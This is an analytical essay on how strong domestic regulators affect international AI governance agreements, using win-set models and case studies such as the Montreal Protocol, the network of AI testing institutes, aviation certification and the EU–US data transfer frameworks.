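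This pattern may have other explanations. National Law Review's *United States Ratifies Convention Restricting Use, Emissions, and Handling of Mercury* suggested that the Obama administration may have bypassed the Senate on mercury out of frustration with treaty votes. That could explain the executive agreement, but it would not have supplied the laws missing for the other three treaties. Congress may also be bad at handling environmental treaties in general. Center for Progressive Reform's *Why the United States Should Ratify Ten Pending Environmental Treaties* found that an average of 13 years had passed since the United States signed the ten treaties it examined, and that the reasons for delay varied.

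Two former EPA lawyers, Yang and Fulton (2017), raise a more serious challenge in *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the Basel Convention on Hazardous Wastes*. They argue that the government already has the authority it says it lacks. The existing law on waste exports requires exporters to follow any international agreement that the United States has joined, so ratification would close two of the gaps. The president's emergency economic powers could close the other. They attribute much of the delay to inertia and to cautious agencies that insist on "over-compliance", which means ruling out even remote risks of a breach. If they are right, a conscientious regulator can keep a country out of an agreement that the country would have joined under a more relaxed regulator.

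The Basel Convention also became more controversial while the United States delayed writing the domestic law it needed to join. In 1995 the convention's members adopted an amendment banning exports of hazardous waste from rich countries to poorer ones. The main American campaign group on the issue then opposed joining without the amendment, while industry opposed the amendment. A government that delays writing a domestic law can therefore lose the coalition it had when it signed.

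The mercury case is also limited as evidence, because the United States could join easily partly because the treaty asked it to do little that it was not already doing. The drafters built the convention around methods such as "best available techniques" for controlling emissions, which American regulators had used since the 1970s. The United States also declared that amendments to the convention's annexes would bind it only if it accepted them separately, according to the Minamata Convention's *Parties and Signatories*. With one success and three failures, the comparison can't separate the effect of having the law from the effect of being asked for less. It does suggest that a government with relevant law can join an agreement quickly, and that a capable regulator may not be enough if it lacks the specific powers an agreement requires.

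For AI, this means the content of a promise matters as much as the regulator's general strength. The European Union could make a fairly credible promise to remove a dangerous model from its market, since the Commission can already order this. The United States has no equivalent federal power, so a foreign government would have to guess whether Congress would grant it.

Legal power also does not stop a government from changing its mind. In January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to begin withdrawing from 66 international bodies and agreements. The list, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), included the UN climate convention but not the mercury convention, and Trump said that his review was continuing. The United States could have stayed in the climate convention but chose to leave.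 A partner can learn little about the risk of this kind of voluntary defection from the size of the EPA.

### Companies that want their rivals bound too

Domestic rules can also change what companies want from an international agreement. A company that already meets a costly standard at home loses little if its government signs a treaty containing the same standard, and it gains if the treaty imposes that cost on foreign competitors. In the earlier example, country A could not ratify anything above 60, partly because its companies opposed it. If domestic law already held those companies to 75, they would have less reason to oppose an agreement at 75. If legislators also accepted that level, the range of possible deals with B would grow from 40–60 to 40–75.

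The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre studied this process in *Domestic Sources of International Environmental Policy* (2000), which asks why the United States tried to extend only some of its rules on fisheries, endangered species and air pollution to other countries. It tried hardest when both environmentalists and regulated industries wanted foreigners to follow the rules. DeSombre compared these alliances to those of "Baptists and bootleggers", who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans removed legal competition. Whether other countries then agreed depended heavily on American market power, since the United States usually threatened to block their products.

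The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known example. Congress gave the EPA power to regulate such chemicals in 1977, and the next year American agencies banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as propellants in most aerosol sprays. The European Community, home to some of the largest competing producers, did much less. In 1980 it capped its CFC production capacity and asked for a 30 percent cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols.

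American CFC producers had lost most of their aerosol market, and the EPA was considering limits on the remaining uses, such as refrigeration. In 1980 producers and users of CFCs formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to argue against further American rules that other countries did not share. Regulatory pressure eased when the Reagan administration took office and the EPA lost interest, and DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes. The pressure returned after an environmental group sued the EPA, which agreed in a settlement to decide by a deadline whether to regulate further. In September 1986, with that decision approaching, the Alliance announced that it would support international limits on CFC production, and DuPont soon did the same.

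Industry support made the Montreal Protocol much easier to approve. American negotiators pressed for deep cuts, and the final text required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join, which protected companies in member states from being undercut by companies outside. The Senate approved the protocol in March 1988 by 83 votes to 0.

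This sequence supports the argument that domestic rules help, but also shows how easily the effect can disappear. Companies wanted an international agreement when they expected stricter rules at home, and cared less about one when they no longer expected them as much. A company facing costly regulation can also try to get it repealed, which may be cheaper than persuading a hundred foreign governments to copy it. AI companies disagree about how much regulation they want, and could either seek an international agreement or fight the domestic rules.

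The protocol also came nine years after the aerosol ban. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, published in 1985, greatly increased public concern, although the negotiators did not yet know for certain that CFCs had caused it. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some could expect to profit from the substitutes. DeSombre herself warned against generalising from the case in an article whose title described the protocol as "Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular".

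AI resembles the ozone case in that a few companies dominate the most advanced work. But customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs more easily than a regulator can stop people from using a foreign model over the internet or downloading a copy. The American state laws on transparency and audits also probably cost developers too little to make them campaign for identical laws in China.

Rules can spread even without an agreement. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the EU's privacy law influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries because companies wanted to keep access to the European market. This is evidence of a strong regulator's power, but governments may see less need to negotiate if rules spread this way.

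### Regulators who deal with one another

Much international cooperation happens outside summits, among central bankers, competition authorities and financial regulators who call one another directly, exchange files and agree on common methods. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, described these contacts in *A New World Order* (2004) as a system of government networks. She distinguished networks that exchange information, networks whose members help enforce one another's laws, and networks that bring different rules into line. Like Putnam, she thought it was a mistake to treat the state as a single actor. But Putnam mostly studied how domestic groups limit what a chief negotiator can accept, while Slaughter studied officials who negotiate directly with their foreign counterparts.

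In *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002), the international law scholar Kal Raustiala examined networks of securities, competition and environmental regulators. He argued that such networks usually support treaties rather than replace them. They can fill gaps where no treaty exists, and regulators who have worked together understand one another's systems better when their governments begin to negotiate. Networks can also strengthen weaker regulators, because officials from powerful agencies train their counterparts and export their own methods. Other countries then have a reason to adopt the same methods, since the network becomes more useful to its members as more countries join.

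Securities regulation shows why domestic legal power matters to a network of regulators. During the 1980s the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began signing memoranda with foreign regulators to get evidence about fraud and insider trading. These regulators wanted the same help in return, but the SEC could not always use its powers to gather evidence for them. In 1988 Congress let the SEC use those powers for foreign regulators even when the conduct under investigation did not break American law, which gave it more to offer in exchange for their help.

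Since 2002, a regulator that wants to sign the multilateral memorandum of the International Organization of Securities Commissions has had to show that it has the legal power to obtain bank, brokerage and client records and pass them to regulators abroad. Several governments changed their laws to qualify, and more than 120 authorities have now signed. Similarly, an AI regulator that could compel a developer to hand over test results would have more to offer foreign regulators than one that relied on voluntary disclosure.

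The closest equivalent in AI is a network of national institutes that test advanced models. It launched in 2024 and first met in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network's main practical work has been joint testing. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers evaluated the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to learn whether different laboratories would get comparable results. A later exercise tested models in ten languages, and one in 2025 tested AI agents, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks and their tendency to leak sensitive information. A treaty that relied on each country's own tests would need this technical groundwork, because the same model might otherwise pass in Singapore and fail in London just because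 the testers had set up the test differently.

None of this amounts to joint regulation. The network cannot bind its members, and most of the institutes cannot bind the companies they test. The European AI Office is an exception, because it belongs to an institution with legal powers over developers. The American member relies on voluntary arrangements, so it can't offer what the SEC could offer after 1988.

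Politicians can also redirect such a network. The word "safety" was removed from the American institute's name in June 2025 and from the network's that December, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by the recent graduate Yaqi Li, interprets the first change as part of a broader American turn from managing shared risks to competing over technology. In September 2025 a senior White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The testers stayed in contact during this period, but they couldn't use that contact to set limits that their governments opposed.

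China was not a founder, a serious gap in a network meant to help with agreements on the most advanced models. In February 2025 it created its own AI Development and Safety Research Network, a coalition that includes bodies with close government ties. Li finds that contact between American and Chinese researchers grew even as official cooperation collapsed. For example, the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in March 2026 to compare how the two countries regulate the most capable models. Brookings and Tsinghua University have also produced a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions for each.

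These contacts may make later negotiations easier, but the participants have been researchers, who have no power to exchange a developer's records or enforce a limit. Li doubted that any official bilateral framework would follow during the Trump administration. Six months after the Fudan meeting, the two governments agreed on their channel for AI incidents. It is unclear how much the earlier exchanges contributed, and the governments still had to make the decision.

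### National bodies as part of an agreement

The most direct argument for strong regulators is that an AI agreement could not work without them. An international body is unlikely to have the staff to watch every developer and data centre, or the legal power to fine a company or seize its computers, so national regulators would have to do this.

Trager and colleagues based a proposal on this division of labour, published a few months before the first global AI safety summit in November 2023. They called for an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than individual companies or models. A country would be certified if its oversight system met agreed minimum standards, and its own regulator would apply those standards to its developers.

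| Task | National authorities | International AI Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Put them into domestic law | Brings governments together to agree on minimum standards |
| Developers | Oversee them and respond to violations | Monitors them directly where a country asks for help |
| Checking | Show how their oversight works | Assesses whether the country's oversight meets the standards |
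| Penalties | Restrict trade with uncertified countries | Grants or refuses certification |

As a penalty, certified countries could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries the specialised chips needed to develop AI. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Governments usually have to act together to enforce an agreement each time someone breaks it, and each is tempted to leave the effort to others. Under this rule, every member's domestic law would already require enforcement, so governments would have to coordinate to avoid it.

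The model comes largely from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum standards and audits how well each country oversees its own airlines. National authorities use these standards to decide which foreign airlines to admit; the agency itself does not ground planes. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short, it can restrict that country's airlines. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if they meet the UN agency's standards. Shipping works similarly. Foreign ports may detain or turn away ships from a country that fails to meet international standards.

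Governments may also prefer to leave AI inspections to national regulators because foreign inspectors inside their leading laboratories could learn how to copy a model. Under this plan, a government's own officials would deal with the companies, which Trager and colleagues think would ease such worries and allow a quicker response to violations. They therefore recommend helping countries build domestic regulatory capacity while governments negotiate the international body. However, the proposal covers only civilian AI, because they expected military agreements to take longer.

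More recent proposals give national authorities harder jobs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require governments to locate the advanced chips in their territory and bring any cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared facility, where monitors could check how the chips were used. Some clusters of that size fit in an ordinary office. Finding them would take sales records, cooperation from chip sellers and cloud companies, the power to search premises, and penalties for hiding equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is closer to the plan of Trager and colleagues, since it would also make access to chips depend on certification.

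*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways governments could check one another's compliance. The six are largely independent, so one could catch what another missed. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. Much of the technology still has to be built or tested against a determined cheat. National authorities would need legal power to make companies install the equipment, let inspectors in and protect employees who reported violations, even where monitoring devices did most of the checking.

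The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a country joins a treaty before its domestic arrangements are in place. The convention requires every member to designate a national authority and to pass laws applying its bans to people and companies. The United States ratified it in April 1997, before passing all the legislation it needed. Congress passed the implementing law 18 months later, and the rules for companies took longer still, so international inspectors could not begin routine inspections of the US commercial chemical industry until 2000. The government had wanted to join and had not hidden anything, but for about three years it could not fully do what it had promised.

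A country does not always need a national authority before it joins an agreement, though. Trager and colleagues propose letting countries with little regulatory capacity ask the international body to monitor companies for them, which would pool expertise and make membership cheaper. A country with only a few large data centres might need just a short law granting inspectors access and a small office to receive them. The United States and China could not rely on this arrangement as easily because they have many sites, and those sites contain secrets.

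A strong national regulator can also help its country cheat. Its officials know what inspectors look for, control access to sites and may share the government's interest in winning. Rival governments would therefore want evidence that does not depend on the regulator's word, so Baker and colleagues propose several independent ways of checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likewise separates the domestic regulator from the body that verifies a treaty.

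Trust in a capable regulator can be misplaced even when nobody is cheating. For decades, aviation authorities around the world relied heavily on the FAA's judgement that American aircraft were safe. The FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did, and European regulators later insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. The European regulators could do this because they had engineers who understood aircraft and the authority to keep the plane out of their airspace. A government that wanted to check another country's assurances about an AI model would need comparable experts of its own.

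## The case that strong regulators make agreements harder

When regulators can protect a country by themselves, as Europe's did with the 737 MAX, its government has less to fear if international talks fail. Its regulators may also resist an agreement that would change their rules, or be able to block one. Its negotiators may use strict domestic law to demand terms that the other side can't accept. These effects could make AI agreements harder to reach, but most of the evidence comes from trade and data protection, not AI.

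### Agreements have to fit the rules already in force

A country with no AI law can consider many designs for an international agreement. Once it has a law, it has an agency that enforces the law, companies that have paid to comply and campaigners who fought for it. All of them may lose something if an agreement requires a different law. Putnam quotes Henry Kissinger's complaint that governments become reluctant "to hazard a hard-won domestic consensus in an international forum".

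Companies' spending on compliance can add to this resistance. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a global company that faces many sets of rules complies with the strictest, then lobbies other governments to adopt it, and its investment in compliance becomes a barrier to competitors. Such a company might oppose an agreement that replaced those rules with cheaper ones, because new competitors would avoid a cost it had already paid.

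Agencies have their own reasons to resist compromise. Putnam expects the group that cares most about an issue to take the most extreme position on it. In talks on the law of the sea, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes, while the Interior Department cared most about mining the seabed. If each agency sets the national position on its own issue, other countries will almost certainly reject the package. The same could happen in AI talks if an AI regulator set the position on testing standards and a commerce ministry set the position on chips.

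In the earlier example, country A could ratify limits from 20 to 60 and country B from 40 to 90. Suppose A passes a law equivalent to a limit of 35, B passes one equivalent to 75, and neither will accept an agreement more than 15 points from its own law. A's range becomes 20 to 50 and B's becomes 60 to 90, so no deal is possible. If both had passed laws at 50, they could still agree easily. Existing rules are most likely to obstruct an agreement when countries have regulated separately and differently.

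Some AI rules already differ. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10^25 training operations, while California's law on frontier models starts at 10^26. Negotiators could probably settle on one number, but reconciling the institutions would be harder, since the EU relies on the Commission, Illinois on independent auditors and China on security assessments.

But negotiators can sometimes work around a law that neither side can change. The EU has banned imports of beef from cattle treated with growth hormones since 1989. In 1998 the World Trade Organization ruled that the ban lacked a proper risk assessment, but the EU kept it, and the United States put punitive tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. The two sides reached a deal only in 2009, twenty years after the ban began. The EU kept its ban but let in more beef from untreated cattle, and the United States agreed to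 lift its tariffs in stages.

An AI agreement could likewise let countries recognise one another's tests without adopting the same law. Such recognition would be less useful for a limit on training, because there is no equivalent of untreated beef to sell instead. AI rules are also newer than the hormone ban and may be easier to change. In November 2025, before most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems had taken effect, the European Commission proposed postponing them.

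### One more body that can say no

Each additional veto player is another actor who can block an agreement. *Vetoing Co-operation* (Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse, 2007) tested this idea on trade agreements, using a model that builds on Putnam's.

In the model, a government, a foreign government and a domestic veto player each have a preferred level of trade barriers, and a deal requires all three to prefer it to the current level. A veto player who is more protectionist than the government will block some deals that the government wants. One who is less protectionist has no effect, because the government is already harder to satisfy. Adding a veto player can therefore reduce the chance of agreement but can't increase it.

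Mansfield and colleagues then examined pairs among 194 countries from 1950 to 1999. Each of their 339,910 observations was one pair in one year, and they checked whether the two countries joined the same preferential trade agreement the following year. Such agreements give members better access to one another's markets. Pairs joined one in about 0.7 percent of the observations.

They measured veto players on a scale from 0 to 1 developed by the political scientist Witold Henisz. A country scores higher if more branches of its government can check the executive, and if different parties control those branches. The average score was about 0.18 and the maximum about 0.7. The statistical model also controlled for democracy, trade, the size of each economy, military alliances and disputes, and the distance between the countries.

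Raising one country's score from the average to the maximum cut the predicted chance of an agreement by more than 50 percent, and raising both countries' scores cut it by more than 75 percent. The effect was larger for customs unions, common markets and economic unions, which require more policy change than ordinary trade agreements. The effect was less than half as large when the researchers included arrangements in which Europe opened its markets to poorer countries without asking for the same access in return.

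The effect also shrank by more than half when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between countries. With those controls, raising one country from the average to the maximum would cut the chance of an agreement by roughly 30 percent. That is still a substantial effect, but the drop suggests that the larger figures partly reflect other characteristics of countries with many veto players.

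The finding is also evidence about divided governments, since the study did not measure regulators. Henisz's main scale leaves out even courts, although a version that includes them gave similar results. The finding applies to an AI regulator only if the regulator can block an agreement, which the American, Chinese and European regulators formally cannot do.

Trade resembles AI in that agreements often require new domestic law and impose costs on industries that can lobby against them. The larger effect for customs unions also suggests that veto players would obstruct a limit on training more than a channel for reporting incidents. But trade negotiators have much more practice and many existing agreements to copy. Nearly 300 preferential agreements, covering about half of world trade, were in force by 2006 (Mansfield and Milner, *Votes, Vetoes, and Preferential Trading Agreements*, 2010).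 A government can also see more easily whether a partner has cut its tariffs than whether that partner is secretly training a model. And since only a few countries train the most capable models, an average across 194 countries may be a poor guide to what the United States and China would do.

Those 300 agreements also show that veto players often approve agreements. *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements* (Elsig and Allee, 2017) compared more than a dozen features of trade agreements and found that veto players systematically influence what the agreements include. A regulator with a veto might therefore change an AI agreement rather than prevent it.

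The model of Mansfield and colleagues also implies that a regulator's veto would not harm an agreement if the regulator wanted the agreement more than the president did. An AI safety agency might want a strict limit more than the president did, though it might still reject a weak one that replaced its own rules. Democracies tend to have more veto players, but they may also have an advantage that offsets this. With the number of veto players held constant, they signed more trade agreements than other countries. When the researchers attributed to democracy all the variation it shared with veto players, its overall effect was close to zero.

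### Regulating foreign companies without a treaty

Putnam expects self-sufficient countries to make fewer international agreements and to drive harder bargains in those they do make, because they lose less if talks fail. A strong regulator could make a country more self-sufficient in AI safety.

Suppose a country has no protection without an agreement, and an agreement would give it protection worth 50. It should be willing to make concessions worth up to 50. If a new regulator can provide protection worth 30 on its own, the agreement adds only 20, so the country should concede no more than 20. The country's willingness to concede falls further if the regulator can also control what foreign companies do.

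Columbia law professor Anu Bradford calls the EU's version of this power the "Brussels effect", the title of her 2020 book. Foreign companies want access to Europe's large market, so they follow its rules there. If making separate versions of a product costs too much, they follow the same rules everywhere. Other governments may then copy the European law. In data protection, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024), this happened especially in countries that lacked the capacity to write their own rules.

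The EU has tried to give the AI Act a similar reach. A passage quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) applies the Act to companies outside the EU if they intend people in the EU to use their systems' output. The EU can therefore impose duties on American developers without US consent, and may see less reason to make concessions to the US in return for a treaty.

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) models these choices step by step. Their summary of the argument starts with a single country, whose government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade the rules. If they evade them, the government either pursues them, perhaps by enforcing its law abroad, or tolerates the evasion. Companies that find the rules too costly can leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China.

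When many countries make these choices at once, the model has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | What makes it more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | Countries keep different rules and accept some evasion | Compliance is cheap and companies gain little from selling one product everywhere |
| Harmonization | Governments bridge their differences through treaties, mutual recognition or joint rules | Differences between national rules become too costly |
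| Unilateral imposition | Companies adopt one strict jurisdiction's rules worldwide | Separate versions are expensive and other governments don't push back |
| Fragmentation | Companies build separate products or abandon some markets | Governments see AI as central to national security or identity |

Governments negotiate common rules in only one of these outcomes. In 2025, Lancieri and colleagues thought that global harmonization and a Brussels effect for AI were both unlikely in the short to medium term. They expected countries to regulate independently in the areas that mattered most to them, such as data and computing power, and to cooperate selectively, perhaps in groups of allies.

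However, in their model, strong regulators can also encourage agreements. When several countries enforce different rules, companies may ask governments to harmonize them. The researchers point to merger control, where competition authorities aligned their reviews more closely because a single country could block a large international merger at great cost. Companies would have had little reason to want this if most authorities had been too weak to block mergers. The authorities have since found it harder to keep their approaches aligned as governments put more weight on industrial policy, which is also a large part of AI policy.

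Unilateral rules also have limits as a substitute for a treaty. Companies do not always adopt European rules everywhere. Meta and Apple, for example, have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises the idea that foreign compliance shows respect for European values, since companies may only want to keep access to the market. If so, they could stop following the rules elsewhere once that became profitable.

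Market access rules don't cover everything that might endanger the people in a market. The EU can keep a faulty chatbot off its market, for example, but it can't use market access to stop a foreign military from training a model that the military doesn't intend to sell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that an AI system can cause harm outside the country where a company built it, and that companies may move to avoid strict rules. It also lists costs of coordination, including slow negotiations, less national control and less room to experiment.

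A strong regulator might also make a treaty more valuable, by giving its government the means to carry it out and check on others. In the example above, suppose the regulator raised the value of an agreement from 50 to 90 while also providing protection worth 30 without one. The agreement would then add 60, and the country could concede more than before it had a regulator. The result depends on whether the regulator adds more to the value of an agreement or to the protection a country has without one. For product safety, it may mostly add to that protection. AI Futures Project's estimate that an American halt would gain only about a year suggests that a country acting alone can protect itself much less well from a race to train more capable models.

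### The advantage and danger of tied hands

A negotiator may also want strict domestic rules as a bargaining tool. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that "the power of a negotiator often rests on a manifest inability to make concessions". He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying $16,001 would then cost him $21,001 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet and has no better offer, the seller should accept $16,000.

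Schelling thought law could work like the bet. If Congress limits what American negotiators can accept, foreign governments can read the limit for themselves. But he also warned that a negotiator might commit irreversibly to demanding more than the other side can concede. The house buyer would have gained nothing from the bet if the seller had needed $17,000.

Putnam applies this argument to the negotiations in which the United States agreed to hand over the Panama Canal. The secretary of state warned the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. President Carter wrote personally to Omar Torrijos, Panama's leader, that further American concessions would seriously threaten the treaty's chances in the Senate. Carter and his secretary of state could use American opposition to the treaty to get better terms without opposing the treaty themselves.

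The warnings were largely true. In 1978 the Senate approved each of the two canal treaties by 68 votes to 32, only one more than it needed. Senators also added a condition to the first treaty that allowed American troops to reopen the canal by force. This angered Panamanians so much that Torrijos considered rejecting the treaties, and the Senate had to add a statement to the second one disclaiming any right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. The Senate's power had strengthened Carter's position in the negotiations, but it then nearly prevented the agreement.

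Strict AI laws could have the same effect. European negotiators might say truthfully that Parliament would reject an agreement much weaker than the AI Act, and get stricter terms as a result. If American law prevented US negotiators from accepting those terms, there would be no deal. Chinese negotiators would probably find it harder to use this tactic. Putnam argues that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can't claim as credibly that domestic pressure prevents them from accepting a deal. In AI talks, Americans might assume that China's leaders could overrule any regulator.

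Putnam notes that the other side may insist that a negotiator secure enough freedom at home before talks begin. It may also demand more in return for the risk that ratification will fail, and has a reason to exaggerate its doubts. Political scientists have since tested Schelling's argument, with mixed results.

A clear domestic law might also prevent some failures. In the earlier example, talks could collapse because A thought B was bluffing about what it could ratify. A published law that B's government could not easily change would show A that the limit was real, and talks could then continue if A could accept that limit. Such laws are most dangerous to an agreement when both sides have them, or when one side adopts one before learning what the other can concede.

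### Three transatlantic data agreements

Since 2000 the United States and the European Union have made three non-treaty agreements on personal data, and the EU's highest court has struck down two of them. In each case, the American side promised certain protections, and the European Commission then decided they were adequate under European law.

| Agreement | In force | Main American protections | What happened |
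|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | 2000–2015 | Companies promised to follow privacy principles, which the Federal Trade Commission enforced | The Court of Justice struck it down |
| Privacy Shield | 2016–2020 | Written assurances about surveillance and an ombudsperson in the State Department | The Court of Justice struck it down |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since 2023 | An executive order limiting surveillance and a review court in the Justice Department | In force, with an appeal pending |

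The agreements exist because of a strict European law. Since 1995 the EU has generally barred companies from sending personal data to countries that do not protect it adequately. The United States had no general privacy law for companies, so Safe Harbour let individual American companies receive personal data from the EU if they publicly promised to follow a set of principles.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed how much access US agencies had to data held by technology companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook to the Irish data protection regulator, which supervised the company's European business. The regulator declined to investigate because the Commission had decided that Safe Harbour offered adequate protection. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish courts, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

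On 6 October 2015 the Court ruled that protection in another country must be "essentially equivalent" to protection in the EU. It ended the Safe Harbour agreement by striking down the Commission's decision on it, objecting to American authorities' general access to the content of communications and to the lack of legal remedies for Europeans. It also strengthened national regulators by ruling that they must be able to investigate complaints like Schrems's, even where the Commission has approved an agreement.

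Privacy Shield followed in July 2016. Its ombudsperson was meant to handle Europeans' complaints about surveillance. On 16 July 2020 the Court struck down this agreement too. It found that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the ombudsperson was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies. Companies could still send data under standard contracts, but they had to check whether the contracts gave enough protection in practice.

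Three years passed before the next agreement took effect. In October 2022, President Biden signed an executive order that limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate and created the Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. The Commission approved the new framework on 10 July 2023. Wery (2025) reported in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* that the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, upheld the decision in September 2025.

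The EU-US Data Privacy Framework was still in force in November 2026, with more than 3,700 participating organisations (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who lost in the General Court, has appealed to the Court of Justice, arguing that the review court is not independent and that the safeguards against bulk data collection are too weak.

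*Trump v. Slaughter* created another problem on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court upheld the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. EU law requires independent oversight of data protection, and *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by the privacy group noyb, counts 259 places where the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC. Schrems, noyb's founder, argues that the framework has lost its legal basis.

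Officials on both sides disagree with Schrems. As Duball reported, an American official said the agency could still enforce companies' promises, and a Commission official said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. The EU's board of national data protection regulators was worried enough to ask the Commission for a review in July. Schrems said in August that his lawyers were drafting a new challenge, but he had not filed it when Duball reported.

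Strong European law made agreement harder in this case. European and American political leaders twice approved arrangements that the Court then struck down. The first ruling left companies without an agreement for nine months, and the second for three years. In Putnam's terms, the Court removed from the EU's win-set every deal that fell short of "essentially equivalent" protection, including the deals that the American government found easiest to offer.

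But the rulings also led to concessions that diplomacy alone had not. After Snowden's revelations, the Commission asked for 13 improvements to Safe Harbour in November 2013, and the two sides were still negotiating when the Court ruled almost two years later. They announced the outline of Privacy Shield within four months of the ruling. After the second ruling, the United States offered more, replacing the ombudsperson with a body that could bind the intelligence agencies. The rulings gave the Commission the kind of leverage that Schelling described, because it could truthfully say that it had no power to accept less.

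However, the concessions depend heavily on the executive branch. noyb points out that the review court is part of the Justice Department, and that a president can change the order that created it at any time. Congress could offer a more durable remedy by giving Europeans better access to ordinary federal courts, but the European judges who insisted on stronger protection could not make it do so.

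Business also kept both sides negotiating. The Hague Insider's *Could a US Supreme Court ruling bring down the EU-US Data Privacy* (2026) describes thousands of European organisations as dependent on American cloud providers. In the current appeal, the Court has allowed Microsoft to take part in support of the Commission, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft поможет Еврокомиссии отстоять механизм передачи данных из ЕС в США* (2026). A limit on AI training would restrict companies instead of keeping a market open to them, so they would have less reason to demand a replacement if a court struck it down. A three-year gap would also matter more. After 2020, companies were able to keep sending data under standard contracts, but no contract between companies could replace a limit on training that governments had failed to renew.

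## The case that the effect depends on what kind of strength a regulator has

The mercury treaty and the transatlantic data agreements seem to support opposite conclusions about whether strong regulators help international agreements, but the institutions involved were strong in different ways. The American environmental regulator had the legal authority to carry out an agreement, while the EU's Court of Justice had the power to strike one down. If these kinds of strength have different effects, there may be no general answer.

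### Officials who can decide for themselves

Putnam expects autonomous officials, who can act without the consent of legislators, companies or voters, to have a larger win-set and so to reach more agreements. In his example, a central bank that politicians can't easily overrule can promise more to other central banks, which is why some people in the 1980s wanted central bankers to have a larger role in international economic policy. But autonomous officials also bargain from a weaker position, because they can't claim that someone at home would reject the other side's terms. Putnam called this part of the "disconcerting ambiguity" of the idea of state strength.

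In the running example, country A can ratify limits on AI training from 20 to 60 and country B can ratify limits from 40 to 90. If they split the difference, they agree on 50. Suppose a new statute lets A's AI regulator conclude agreements without going back to the legislature, and the regulator is willing to go up to 80. The possible deals now run from 40 to 80, and splitting the difference gives 60. The statute makes agreement more likely, but it also makes the limit on A's companies ten points stricter.

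Autonomy helps officials reach an agreement only if they want one. When the White House rejected global governance of AI at the UN in September 2025, freeing it from Congress would not have made an AI treaty more likely.

It also matters whose support the officials depend on. In 1978 the United States and West Germany were discussing the neutron bomb. According to a paper that Putnam quotes, a Christian Democratic government in Bonn might have been able to ask for the weapons, but a Social Democratic one would have found it nearly impossible. Both governments would have had the same constitution and ministries. Putnam agreed with the political scientist Peter Gourevitch that theories of strong and weak states tend to ignore who is governing.

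### Moving a win-set without enlarging it

A strict law can help or hinder an agreement, depending on which deals it rules out. The table shows, with invented numbers, two laws that country A might pass.

| A's domestic law | What A can ratify | Size of A's win-set | Overlap with B (40 to 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 20 to 60 | 40 points | 40 to 60 (20 points) |
| A law that protects developers from limits above 35 | 20 to 35 | 15 points | None |
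| A law that already imposes strict limits on developers | 45 to 80 | 35 points | 45 to 80 (35 points) |

Both laws shrink A's win-set, but the protective law ends any chance of agreement while the strict law increases the overlap from 20 points to 35. Under the strict law, A's companies have less reason to oppose a tough agreement, but A's legislators will no longer accept a deal below 45, because it would undercut their own law.

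The same strict law could prevent an agreement with another country. Suppose country C can ratify only limits from 0 to 40. Without a law, A and C could agree on any limit from 20 to 40, but with the strict law there would be no limit both could accept. An American law modelled on the EU's might therefore make a transatlantic agreement easier and an agreement with a less cautious government harder.

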